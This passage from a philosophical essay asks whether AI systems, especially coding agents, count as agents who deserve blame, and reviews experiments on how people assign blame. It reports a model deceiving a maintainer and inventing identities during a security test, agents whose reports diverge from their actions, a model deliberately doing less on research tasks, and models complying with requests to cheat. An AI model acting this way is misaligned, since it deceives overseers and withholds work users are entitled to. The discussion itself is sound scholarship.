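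Butlin (2023) goes further in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, arguing that reinforcement learning systems in general satisfy plausible conditions for "minimal agency" and that some of them may reasonably be said to act for reasons. Those that may act for reasons use a model of their environment to search ahead, as a chess program does when it calculates how its opponent might reply to each possible move. This view is attractive in Davidson's terms because the model plays the part of a belief about what a move will lead to, the value the program assigns to the outcome plays the part of a desire, and together they cause the move.

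The main objection is that acting for a reason takes more than calculating consequences. According to *two kinds of purposive action*, people who act for reasons are aware of having them. They needn't be thinking about those reasons at the time, but they know they could give them if asked. A chess program selects effective moves without treating anything as a justification for them. It can calculate that a move wins a rook without understanding that winning a rook *counts in favour* of the move.

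The stricter account also has a problem. A cat that goes around a fence to reach its food seems to have a reason for doing so, even though it will never be able to explain it. Butlin assumes that there are several forms of agency, so he could accept that search gives a machine something like the cat's form and not the kind that involves justifying oneself. That would be enough for a shared definition of agency, but not of moral agency, since we don't blame cats for what they do.

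Language models complicate matters because, unlike the chess program, they can explain themselves fluently. Developers first train them to predict text, which resembles supervised learning, and then usually use reinforcement learning to make them better at completing tasks. On Butlin's test, the first stage alone wouldn't produce an agent, but the second might. It is less clear whether the finished models search ahead in his sense, as the chess program does, when they write out a plan. Their explanations also don't always match what they actually did, as *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* found with agents' reports of their own work.

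### Could a coding agent deserve blame?

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit a program's files and run commands to complete a task. It fits List and Pettit's definition of an agent rather well because it tracks what the files contain, has a goal from the user's request, and keeps making changes until its tests pass.

Language models sometimes give inconsistent answers when a question is reworded, so one might doubt that they have real beliefs. *Can AI systems have free will?* cites a reply by Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), who argue that accurate beliefs could help a model predict text, so training may well have produced some. They think whether it did is largely an empirical question.

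An agent can still be beyond blame. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, notes that for Dennett, every moral agent must be an intentional system but not every intentional system is a moral agent. Infants and many animals, for example, are only the former. List and Pettit say that an agent is "fit to be held responsible" if and only if it meets three further conditions:

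- **Normative significance:** it faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- **Judgemental capacity:** it has the understanding and the access to evidence that it needs to judge the options.
- **Relevant control:** it has the control it needs to choose between them.

Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, applied these conditions to the language models of the time and found that control was the condition they had most trouble meeting. A model that writes "action A is better than action B" has not done A by writing it. It controls only its text, so it could be responsible at most for particular pieces of text. This no longer holds for coding agents, because much of what they write is commands that a computer carries out.

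Dai also doubted that we could impose any penalty on a model to hold it responsible. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly argues that punishment matters to people because it can damage their interests and relationships. But List and Pettit's conditions concern whether an agent deserves blame, and someone can deserve blame even if nobody can punish them.

Current AI agents plainly meet the condition of facing a significant choice, if they make choices at all. Mythos 5 faced one in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test. It tried to deceive a software maintainer, when presumably it could have stopped or reported that it was stuck.

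A sceptic may say that a program has no real alternatives because its code and inputs determine what it does. List replies that when we ask why an agent did one thing *rather than* another, we already assume that it had both options, and that we assume the same about people, whose brains may be just as deterministic. This reply puts humans and machines in the same position, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks determinism would rule out blame for humans too.

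**Judging the options.** A coding agent often has the evidence it needs, since it can read the relevant code, instructions and messages. It fails the evidence part of the condition when something crucial is hidden from it, such as what the software will be used for. It is unclear whether it also has the understanding it needs. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* warns that a self-driving vehicle may seem to make an ethical choice without recognising that there was one to make.

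Mythos 5's attempt to hide what it had done suggests that the model represented its conduct as something people would object to. It could have done so without judging the conduct to be wrong, just as a small child who hides a broken vase may know only that his parents will be angry.

List suggests that a moral agent should be *conversable*, meaning that we can challenge its actions with moral reasons and it can give us reasons in return. Coding agents can hold such a conversation, but if they reshape their reports to fit their plans, we can't just assume their justifications are true, as we can't always with people's. The comparison with companies is least helpful here, because a company can set up an ethics committee whose members already know how to make moral judgements.

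List says that a mental state controls an action if the agent would not have acted without that state, and would still have acted with it in other, similar circumstances. For example, my intention to vote "yes" in a meeting controls whether I raise my arm. By this standard, a coding agent's goals often control its actions, because it will edit different code if we ask it to fix a different bug.

It is less clear whether an agent's moral judgements have the same control over what it does. We would need to know whether an agent that judged a deception wrong would refrain from it, and whether it would still refrain if the user reworded the request. Changing a plan is not wrong in itself, but agents abandon their stated steps often enough that what an agent says beforehand is limited evidence of what it will do.

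A coding agent lacks control when its developers have blocked one of its options. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* distinguishes an agent that represents a rule from one that is technically unable to break it. If a filter stops every attempt to delete a database, the agent deserves no credit for leaving the database intact.

Training differs from a filter, as an example List takes from Dennett helps to show. When Martin Luther refused to renounce his criticism of the Church, he supposedly said he could "do no other". List thinks Luther could have renounced it, but only by abandoning his values. An agent whose training makes it unwilling to deceive people may be more like Luther than like someone behind a locked door. But this holds only if the values are its own, and many critics think a machine's values belong to the people who trained it.

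## Accounts on which machines have borrowed agency or none

A machine whose values belong to the people who trained it may still be an agent in a derived sense, through the purposes of the people who make or use it. The philosopher Deborah Johnson has defended one of the best-known versions of this view. Other critics say machines have no agency at all because they lack the self-sustaining organisation of living things. Others say machines can't be moral agents because they feel nothing.

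### The intending to act

Johnson argued in *Computer systems* (2006) that computers are "moral entities" but not moral agents. She took five conditions from standard theories of action:

- The agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an *intending to act*.
- The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
- The agent's internal states cause this behaviour.
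- The behaviour has an effect on the world.
- The effect falls on a moral patient, whom it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers can meet all of these conditions except the one about mental states. For example, a program's inner workings can cause it to send a signal that turns off a life-support machine, killing the patient. But even if we called its inner states mental, she says, none of them would be an intention to act.

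To explain what is missing, Johnson imagines two men, John and Jack, who each have a gun at hand and have the same beliefs and desires about Mary. John shoots and Jack doesn't, because only John forms an intending to act, and he forms it freely. Johnson therefore thinks Davidson's pair of a belief and a desire is not enough. She admits that this freedom is "somewhat mysterious", but thinks morality makes no sense without it.

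Defenders of machine agency can reply that some programs are not deterministic either. Johnson answers that we have "no way of knowing" whether a computer's indeterminism resembles ours in the way that matters morally. That may be true, but if we can't know whether computers have the relevant kind of freedom, we can't conclude from this, as she does, that they "can never be" moral agents.

Johnson's argument about where a machine's behaviour comes from is better. Suppose a landmine explodes under a child years after a war. Neither its designers nor the soldiers who buried it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was in the field, ready to explode. Johnson says much the same about a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them, and learns from each attempt. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it will do, but she says it still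 "learns as it was programmed to learn", and they took a risk by releasing it.

This is a good reason to blame the people, but it doesn't rule out that the program is also an agent, just as an employee is still an agent after being hired.

In "Artefactual Agency and Artefactual Moral Agency" (2014), Johnson and Merel Noorman later separated three concepts of agency that people confuse in this debate. In the first, an agent is anything that helps to bring about an event. In the second, an agent acts for somebody else, as an estate agent does for a seller. The third involves autonomy, and philosophers use it to explain why people are open to praise and blame. Johnson and Noorman think the first two concepts can sensibly apply to artefacts, but they object when writers use a loose analogy with human autonomy to give machines the moral standing that goes with it.

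Perplexity's shopping Assistant helped to cause purchases and made them on a customer's behalf, so it fits both concepts of agency that these accounts allow. A human estate agent fits both too, but she can also refuse to lie to a buyer, and we can blame her if she lies.

### Who did what at Volkswagen

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained a "defeat device", software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test. It turned on emissions controls during the test and turned them off on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

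Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, use the Volkswagen case to show how people and software can produce a fraud together. They call this combination of user, designer and artefact *triadic agency*. They define the user as whoever commissions the artefact for their own ends, so the users here were Volkswagen's top managers, not the drivers.

| Role | Who or what filled it | Contribution to the fraud | Intentions? |
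|---|---|---|---|
| User | Top managers | Demanded both a certain level of performance and a pass in the EPA test | Yes |
| Designer | Engineers | Wrote code that would cheat the test | Yes |
| Artefact | The defeat device | Detected the test and switched the emissions equipment on and off | No |

The managers claimed that the engineers had decided on the device themselves. The engineers had allegedly realised that the engines couldn't meet the standard without more investment and were afraid to say so. Johnson and Verdicchio point out that the managers had still set both goals, and had created a company in which people feared the consequences of failure. The software also made the fraud possible and influenced what the engineers intended to do. But Johnson and Verdicchio hold only the people responsible, because the software had no intentions.

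US courts later sent an engineer and a manager to prison, which fits this analysis well. Volkswagen also pleaded guilty and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, which fits less neatly with Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that responsibility always falls on humans. They could say, though, that fining a company works only because people run it.

Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI. The managers tell it to pass the test without making the car more expensive, and it comes up with the same trick. The scenario was futuristic in 2018, but companies now routinely give coding agents a goal and let them write the software. They would want investigators to ask what the managers were thinking when they delegated the job, and whether the AI's developers had tried to keep it within the law. These are the right questions to ask about people, whether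 or not the AI is an agent.

Their case that the AI itself did not intend to cheat is weaker. They treat it as a mere cause because it is software running on a computer, but they concede that they have no decisive evidence that computation can't produce intentions. They defend the restriction to humans mainly on practical grounds. They say responsibility is a mechanism for motivating people, so it belongs with those who can prevent further fraud.

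That argument rests only on the claim that blaming a machine would do no good, so it can hold even if machines have intentions. Developers can train an AI to stop cheating, but only the developers fear a lawsuit, so for now any pressure to change has to go through them. If a future system changed its conduct because others held it responsible, Johnson and Verdicchio would lose their practical reason for excluding it.

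### Moral roles without agency

Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, accept most of the triadic analysis but find its vocabulary misleading because it uses "agency" for what people have, what software has, and what the two have in combination. They suggest calling the software a "factor" or a "cause" instead.

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, had already developed such a vocabulary. He was responding partly to Johnson and Thomas Powers's 2004 argument that a speed bump is a moral agent because its designers gave it the function of enforcing a rule. Brey proposes a *structural ethics*, which studies whole arrangements of people and things. Anything in the arrangement that helps determine a moral outcome or influences someone's behavior is a *moral factor*. A speed bump and a traffic officer are both intentional factors in safe driving,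 and a pothole that happens to slow cars is an accidental one. The defeat device would be an intentional factor that made the air dirtier.

People are moral factors too, but Brey reserves "moral agent" for beings that can deliberate about right and wrong, that others expect to behave morally, and that are responsible for what they do. He judges concepts by their usefulness, and thinks calling a speed bump a moral agent hides an important difference, since we can reason with a person but can only redesign or remove a speed bump.

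He adds that the two call for different explanations. A speed bump does not intend cars to slow down, so if we want to explain in terms of intentions why a car slowed down, we have to mention the designers and traffic controllers who did intend it.

Brey's test works well for speed bumps, but it creates a problem for the view that machines have only borrowed agency. As far as anyone has reported, neither the developers nor the testers of Mythos 5 intended it to create fake identities, so their intentions can't explain why it did. The natural explanation is that the model was trying to get its code approved. Fourie calls such aims *instrumental goals*, which nobody programmed but which help the AI reach a programmed goal, and argues that they make it harder to attribute what an AI does to particular people.

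A defender of borrowed agency can answer that a satnav also picks side streets that nobody chose, but its destination is still the one the driver typed in. This is a fair reply, so instrumental goals alone don't give a machine its own agency. But a defender who makes it also concedes that people's intentions explain only part of what the machine does, and the rest may be what an investigator most needs to explain.

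Brey recognized that some machines might come to resemble people more than simple artifacts such as speed bumps do. He suggested calling a system that could deliberate morally a "quasi-moral agent" rather than a full moral agent, because it would still lack free will and the capacity for pleasure and pain.

### Agency as a feature of living things

A bacterium has no designer whose purposes it could borrow. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, developed a definition that fits it, with three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient:

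- **Individuality:** the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its environment.
- **Normativity:** some things are good or bad for the system itself, because of what it needs in order to continue.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of its behaviour, and adjusts its dealings with the environment to suit its own norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism makes its membrane and other parts. Sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks. It also changes its movements to reach more sugar. A thermostat does nothing to keep itself in existence, and a cold room is bad for the people in it but not for the thermostat.

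The asymmetry condition excludes cases in which something good merely happens to a living thing. When a nurse looks after a patient, the care serves the patient's needs, but the patient isn't acting.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply these conditions to language models. They argue that a model fails the individuality condition because people and other machines keep it running. It is also hard to say what the individual would be, since it could be the text passing through the model, the network that processes the text, or the hardware underneath. They say the model fails the normativity condition because nothing is at stake for it and its developers choose the measure of error. As evidence, they mention that models could often find their own mistakes when asked but didn't notice them otherwise. This evidence has weakened, since models trained to reason step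 by step now often correct themselves without being asked. The claim that nothing is at stake for the model doesn't depend on this evidence.

They are less strict about asymmetry. A bare language model only responds to prompts, and they compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and has to leave himself notes. But they accept that engineers can make a model more of a source of its own behaviour by giving it memory, planning methods and tools. Luo's dating profile is the kind of thing one would expect from a model with these additions. Their case against today's AI agents therefore depends mostly on individuality and normativity.

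According to Facal, Barandiaran described current AI at the Montreal symposium as intelligence without agency. Floridi calls it the reverse, "agency without intelligence", though both men had chatbots in mind. They disagree at least as much about what "agency" and "intelligence" mean as about what chatbots can do. Clémence Bergerot, who works on reinforcement learning, used nearly the same three criteria but reached a milder conclusion, finding rudimentary forms of each in systems that learn from rewards, although designers set both the system's boundary and its goals.

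Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the definition doesn't require an agent to be alive, although the bacterium is. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves allow that a person's habits can form a self-sustaining network with its own norms. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles to write her lines correctly, though her survival doesn't depend on it. Such norms make the account more plausible for people, who sometimes go on hunger strike or die for a cause.

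It also makes machines harder to exclude. Suppose an AI agent rented its own servers, paid for them by doing freelance programming, and would be deleted if it ran out of money. Things could go well or badly for it, and it would be working to keep itself going. Barandiaran and Almendros might object that, unlike a bacterium, it doesn't make its own parts, but a network of habits doesn't build the body it depends on either.

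A functionalist would question why an agent needs to have anything at stake. A coding agent seems to pursue a goal even if it gains nothing from success. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that it is hard to deny that language models are agents on theories that explain the mind as the processing of representations. They reject those theories, so their argument will persuade only readers who reject them too.

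Like other broad definitions, this one also tells us little about moral agency, since nobody blames bacteria for causing pneumonia.

### Does a moral agent have to feel?

Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. It would wince when hurt and apologise for hurting others, but feel nothing. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms are much like this, and that it prevents them from being moral agents:

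1. To understand what it means to inflict pain, one must know from experience what pain is.
2. Something that feels nothing has no such knowledge, and cannot value anything.
3. Something that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
4. Algorithms feel nothing, so they cannot be moral agents.

An algorithm might store "values", each with a number for its importance, but Véliz regards these as only items on a list. Her view also ties moral agency to being a moral patient more closely than usual. If only beings that feel can be moral agents, and the interests of beings that feel count morally, then every moral agent is also a moral patient.

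Patricia Gautrin gave a functionalist answer in Montreal. On her view, a moral agent must be able to process information, weigh alternatives and make decisions in situations that matter ethically, and none of this requires experience. She drew on John Sullins, who argues in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006) that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person. On his account, the robot must be largely independent of its programmers and operators, and we must be able to explain its behaviour only by attributing to it something like an intention to do good or harm. Its behaviour must also show an understanding of its responsibility to others.

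Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and we still hold them responsible if they hit someone. So Véliz's first premise can't mean that a moral agent must have felt the kind of pain it inflicts. She could reply that these people know fear, grief and loneliness, so they understand what it is to suffer. That seems right, and it leaves her with the more modest claim that a being with no feelings at all couldn't understand why suffering matters. That claim is hard to test on people, because everyone we could ask has feelings.

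The disagreement comes down to what it takes to act for a moral reason. Imagine a care robot that loosens its grip whenever a patient winces, and would do so in many other situations where it was hurting someone. If acting for a reason only requires that the reason make the right kind of difference to what one does, the robot loosens its grip for a moral reason. If it also requires caring about the patient, and caring is a feeling, the robot does not act for a moral reason.

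Either way, feeling seems to matter more for blame than for action. If the robot ignored the wince and broke the patient's wrist, we could say it had acted badly, in a thin sense, and we would want someone to repair it. But it could not feel guilt, and resenting it would have little point. Véliz's argument is therefore a better reason not to blame machines than to deny that they act.

It also depends on the premise that the machines feel nothing, which is very plausible for a spam filter. The premise is harder to establish for more complex systems because, as Tegan Maharaj noted in Montreal, consciousness has no widely accepted computational equivalent that researchers could look for.

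### Whose goals are they?

Many of these critics also make a simpler argument, that machines aren't agents because agents pursue their own goals and machines pursue goals that people give them. In Montreal, Cossette-Lefebvre said that AI systems interact and adapt but that their goals remain "externally assigned". Marion Korosec-Serfaty traced this idea to Aristotle, who held that natural things have an internal source of purpose, whereas artefacts get their purpose from someone else. According to Facal, participants generally agreed that current systems pursue goals assigned from outside.

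The conclusion follows only if a goal that came from someone else can't also be one's own. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, warned against holding AI to stricter standards than we apply to humans, because biology, upbringing and other outside influences shape us as well. Nobody chooses to like sugar, and few people choose the religion or ambitions they grow up with. If an outside origin disqualified a goal, humans would have hardly any goals of their own.

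A critic can reply that shaping someone is different from assigning them a goal. Evolution had no plan for us, and parents rarely get exactly the child they had in mind, whereas developers choose a target and train the system until it gets close. This is a real difference, but it doesn't settle whether the goal belongs to the system or to its developers. Suppose a couple choose an embryo for its musical potential and train their daughter from age three to be a pianist. If she grows up to love the piano, she plays for reasons of her own, even though her parents planned for her to be a pianist.

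What can happen to a goal once someone has it seems to matter more. The pianist can ask herself whether she really wants this life, and give it up. Her parents can plead with her but can't reset her. A user can replace a coding agent's goal with one sentence, and the agent's developers can retrain it. An officer can also change a soldier's task with one order, but the soldier has further aims, such as serving her country or earning a living, that explain why she obeys and when she would refuse. The argument from assigned goals is therefore most convincing for systems that have no aims beyond the current task and can't question that task, but it doesn't show that no machine could be an agent.

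OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did less on some research tasks, and that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. This is some evidence that today's models don't simply adopt whatever goal they receive, and it counts against the idea that such a model is only a channel for its user's purposes. It also suggests that a model's moral judgements can affect what it does, which List and Pettit's condition of control requires.

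But an association doesn't prove that the doubts caused the drop, or show that they were the model's own in any deep sense. Developers train models to object to harmful requests, so people may have given the model two conflicting aims.

Sebo's warning applies here too. Suppose a clerk raised by pacifists works slowly on an arms contract because she has doubts about it. Even though her pacifism came from her parents, we would still attribute the slowdown to her, and her employer would be right to complain to her and not to them. To treat the model differently, we would need a reason other than the origin of its doubts. One possible reason is that the clerk can reconsider her pacifism, defend it to her colleagues, and abandon it if they convince her. We can't tell from the drop in the model's work whether it can do the same with its doubts or can only produce the text of such a conversation.

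## Whether a shared definition shifts blame or lowers the standing of people

Some critics think it could be unwise to call machines agents even if some machines have goals and doubts of their own. They expect a shared definition to lead people to blame machines for harms that companies and users should answer for, which is the worry behind Suchman's complaint about hidden authors. They also expect people to think less of one another once machines count as agents in the same sense.

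The prediction about blame comes true only if several things happen in turn:

1. A shared definition changes how people describe machines.
2. The new description makes people see more agency in the machines.
3. Seeing more agency makes people blame the machines more, and the humans behind them less.
4. The change in blame affects who pays or who gets punished.

The feared result, as *Rethinking personhood and agency* describes it, is that people excuse a harmful outcome by saying that "the system decided".

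There is very little evidence that definitions change descriptions. Researchers have shown people stories and videos in which a machine sounds more or less like an agent, but none of the experiments discussed here taught anyone a definition of agency. Companies don't seem to need a definition to describe their products as agents. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) quotes a Google announcement that its Gemini model "can understand, explain and generate high-quality code". The writer of that announcement may have had no view about what agency is, and would probably have written the same sentence even if every philosopher had agreed that machines have none.

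### Does a description make a machine seem more like an agent?

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, made three short videos about large language models. One presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and explained which tasks they suit. The third presented them as possible companions with agency and intentions. The researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults without expertise in AI to watch one of the videos or none, then asked to what extent they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

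People who watched the companion video attributed more of these mental capacities to the models than the other groups did. The machine and tool videos changed how people felt about the models, but not which capacities they thought the models had. A follow-up with 604 people nine months later showed the same pattern.

So a description can make a machine seem to have more of a mind, but calling it a tool didn't make it seem to have less of one. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to correct the public's picture of AI by changing the vocabulary. The machine video did have a different benefit in the follow-up, where it made people less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves.

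The companion video also went well beyond what most shared definitions imply. Floridi and Sanders's definition, for example, doesn't mention mental states, so it seems very unlikely to lead readers to conclude that software gets tired.

### From perceived agency to blame

In October 2018, Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait, *Edmond de Belamy*, for $432,500, more than forty times its estimate. The auction house announced that the portrait was "not the product of a human mind". All the money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had selected and printed the image, and none went to Robbie Barrat, a young programmer whose code Obvious had apparently adapted.

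In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) based an experiment on this episode. About 320 people read a story about a similar artwork. In one version, a human artist used the AI as a tool, and in the other, the AI was an artist acting independently. Participants rated how responsible everyone was and divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans.

The agent version made the AI seem more human, and participants held it more responsible. They held the human artist less responsible, by a little under 0.4 standard deviations as estimated from the published statistics, and reduced the artist's share of the money by about 0.6. This is what the critics predicted. However, participants gave more responsibility and money to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, so credit shifted towards the technologist and away from the artist, who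 had trained and used the system. If the same thing happened in the Amazon case, calling the Assistant an agent would draw attention away from the customer and towards the company that built it, rather than hiding the company's role as author.

Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their two versions differed in what the AI did as well as in the words used to describe it. An AI that works alone leaves the artist less to take credit for, so some of the shift may have been reasonable.

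Petersen and Almor came closer to changing only the wording. They wrote two accounts of a medical chatbot called Dr. A.I., whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In the agent version, the chatbot "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." Each of 122 students read one version, then rated the responsibility of the chatbot, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

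The averages hardly differed. The chatbot averaged 50 in the agent version and 49 in the instrument version. The company averaged 72 and 69, so students held it slightly more responsible when the chatbot sounded like an agent. The predicted effects appeared only in statistical models that included each student's experience with AI. In these models, less experienced students blamed the chatbot more when it sounded like an agent, and the agent wording lowered the company's responsibility. Petersen and Almor rightly point out that averages can mislead when so many ratings are exactly 0, 50 or 100. But their conclusion that such language is "dangerous" because it can stop people holding companies to account is a strong one to draw from this effect, since the company's raw averages differed in the opposite direction.

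Grammar can affect how we judge people. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which readers blamed a Mrs Smith more, and thought she should pay more, if she "toppled the candle" than if "the candle toppled". Other researchers have since replicated it. But "the candle toppled" leaves Mrs Smith out of the action, whereas both stories about Dr. A.I. mention the company and the lawsuit against it. Readers who already know whom the families are suing may not give much attention to the subject of the verb.

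A machine's actions seem to matter far more than what we call it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), about 160 people read one of three versions of a story in which a user's AI hacks into bank accounts. The versions differed in who chose the goal of making money and who chose hacking as the method. Participants rated the AI and the user separately, so blaming one more did not require blaming the other less.

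| Who made the choices | Blame for the AI (0–100) | Blame for the user (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose the goal and the method | 73 | 49 |

These differences are large, but they don't show that autonomous machines distract people from the real culprits. The user orders a robbery in the first version but only asks for money in the second, so she deserves less blame in the second, whatever we think about the AI.

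Other results suggest that people don't put humans and machines in the same moral class even when the machine makes the decision. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human decided to hack the banks, participants rated the human's blame at 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same decision. When they added a developer who had neglected safety testing, participants blamed the user less and the AI about as much as before. Participants apparently recognised the developer's role even though the machine was autonomous.

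One finding does support the critics. In a further study, the vignette split the AI into a language model that made the plan and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. The user still only asked for money, but her blame rating fell from 50 to 28. This comparison, like those for the swapped roles and the added developer, is between people recruited for separate studies, so it is weaker evidence than the differences in the table. It still suggests that a company could make users, and perhaps itself, look less responsible by describing its product as a team of agents.

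Using AI can also increase the blame on a human. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. British participants blamed someone more for writing a harmful text with a language model than for writing it alone. In *The Double Standard of Ownership*, participants never blamed property that could act for itself more than they blamed its owner, but the paper also notes that people often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. A general rule would be hard to find in these results, and they don't fit well with the idea that we blame people less when a machine seems to have more agency.

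### Cheating through a machine

Even if onlookers still blame the user, users might find it easier to misbehave when a machine acts for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants watched ten rolls of a die and reported the results, earning from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. They could easily lie, but 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest.

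Other participants had to let a machine report for them. When they specified which number it should report for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they chose a set of examples for it to learn from, about half did. When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

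Köbis and colleagues attribute this to how explicit people's instructions had to be. Someone who tells a machine to report every two as a six knows she is asking for a lie, but if she only has to turn a dial towards profit, she can leave the details to the machine and avoid thinking of herself as a liar.

This study varied how participants controlled the machines, not whether they thought of them as agents, so it doesn't prove that treating machines as agents corrupts us. The machine with the dial was a very basic program that adjusted the list of numbers until it reached a target total. Few people would call it an agent, yet participants cheated most when using it. When participants instead wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked for no more cheating from a language model than from another person. In a similar game about paying tax, people told machines to declare slightly less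 of their income than they told human agents to declare, 83% on average compared with 85%.

The bigger difference was in how the agents responded. When told to cheat fully, human agents complied roughly 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The language models, all released in 2023 or 2024, complied about 60% of the time in the tax game and 95% in the die game. Many people are unwilling to lie for somebody else, and that protects the rest of us when dishonest people delegate. An employer who treats humans and machines as interchangeable might remove this protection, though a shared definition does not do so by itself.

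*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegation increased prosocial behavior in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, so delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. The rules of the game and the controls of the machine probably matter more than whether we think of the machine as an agent.

### "The chatbot did it" in court

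Courts and legislatures can stop a change in blame from affecting who pays. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. This was wrong, as another page on the site showed. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and the airline refused a refund, though an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

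In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". The tribunal wrote that, "in effect", this argument treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called the suggestion "remarkable" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website. People often cite the case as one in which a company claimed that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the decision is less clear about whether Air Canada itself said so.

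Calling the chatbot an agent would not have freed Air Canada from liability. Companies are normally liable for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work, even though nobody doubts that staff are agents. Air Canada would still have been liable if a human employee had given Moffatt the same wrong answer.

California has nevertheless ruled out the defence in advance. Under *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI they "developed, modified, or used" may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California tech legislation roundup*.

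Lawmakers were acting against a problem that had barely arisen. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no successful use of the defence and cited Air Canada as its example of an attempt. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) added that nobody seemed to have tried the defence in California, and that it would probably have failed. This is some evidence against the claim that talk of machine agency already lets companies escape liability, although companies may make such arguments in settlements that never reach a judge.

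The Assembly committee also took a side in the dispute over definitions, writing that AI systems "are not responsible actors; they are tools". The statute doesn't depend on that view. It defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and doesn't rule out that an AI can cause harm autonomously. It only stops the defendant from using that as an excuse. A judge who thinks machines are agents in the same sense as people could apply the statute without contradicting that belief.

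The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that the bill would exclude relevant evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's fault. The final law expressly allows all three. A developer can therefore still argue that it took reasonable care and that no one could have predicted what its AI would do. If the jury agrees, the victim may get nothing in a negligence case, despite the ban on blaming the AI.

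### When nobody seems to be at fault

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave this problem its usual name in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004). He argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know what it will do and control it. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict its behavior, and the operator can control it by following the manual, but neither is possible with a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. One of his examples is a lift that learns an office building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what they do.

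The usual reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't foresee exactly how it will turn out. The company that installed the lift knew that the lift would sometimes behave oddly. This reply makes a good case for blaming reckless developers, but a weaker one for blaming careful developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection itself accepted that AI will eventually take some actions that its owner didn't want and that can't be traced to a human design choice.

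Fourie observes that, after several security incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI and Anthropic systems, nobody attributed the unauthorised actions to the company as a whole or to the developers who had set up the tests. This shows how easily an incident can end without anyone being named as responsible. It isn't a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, though, because an investigation might have found someone at fault.

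List argues that a shared definition could help close gaps in responsibility. He and Pettit had made a similar case about companies. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but each individual's share of the fault seemed too small for the scale of the disaster. If the company is itself an agent, we can hold it responsible for what individual blame doesn't cover. List suggests that we could likewise require AI systems in high-stakes settings to be fit to be held responsible, so that they don't leave a gap when no human is to blame.

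The comparison between companies and machines is weaker when we ask what happens after we assign responsibility. A ferry company has money to compensate families, and its managers, fearing another scandal, can reform it. Blaming a program with no money gives the families only something to be angry at, and it may also be convenient for the program's developers. List and Pettit say that a company's responsibility does not cancel that of its members. The same could hold for machines and their makers, but juries would need firm rules to keep them from blaming only the machine.

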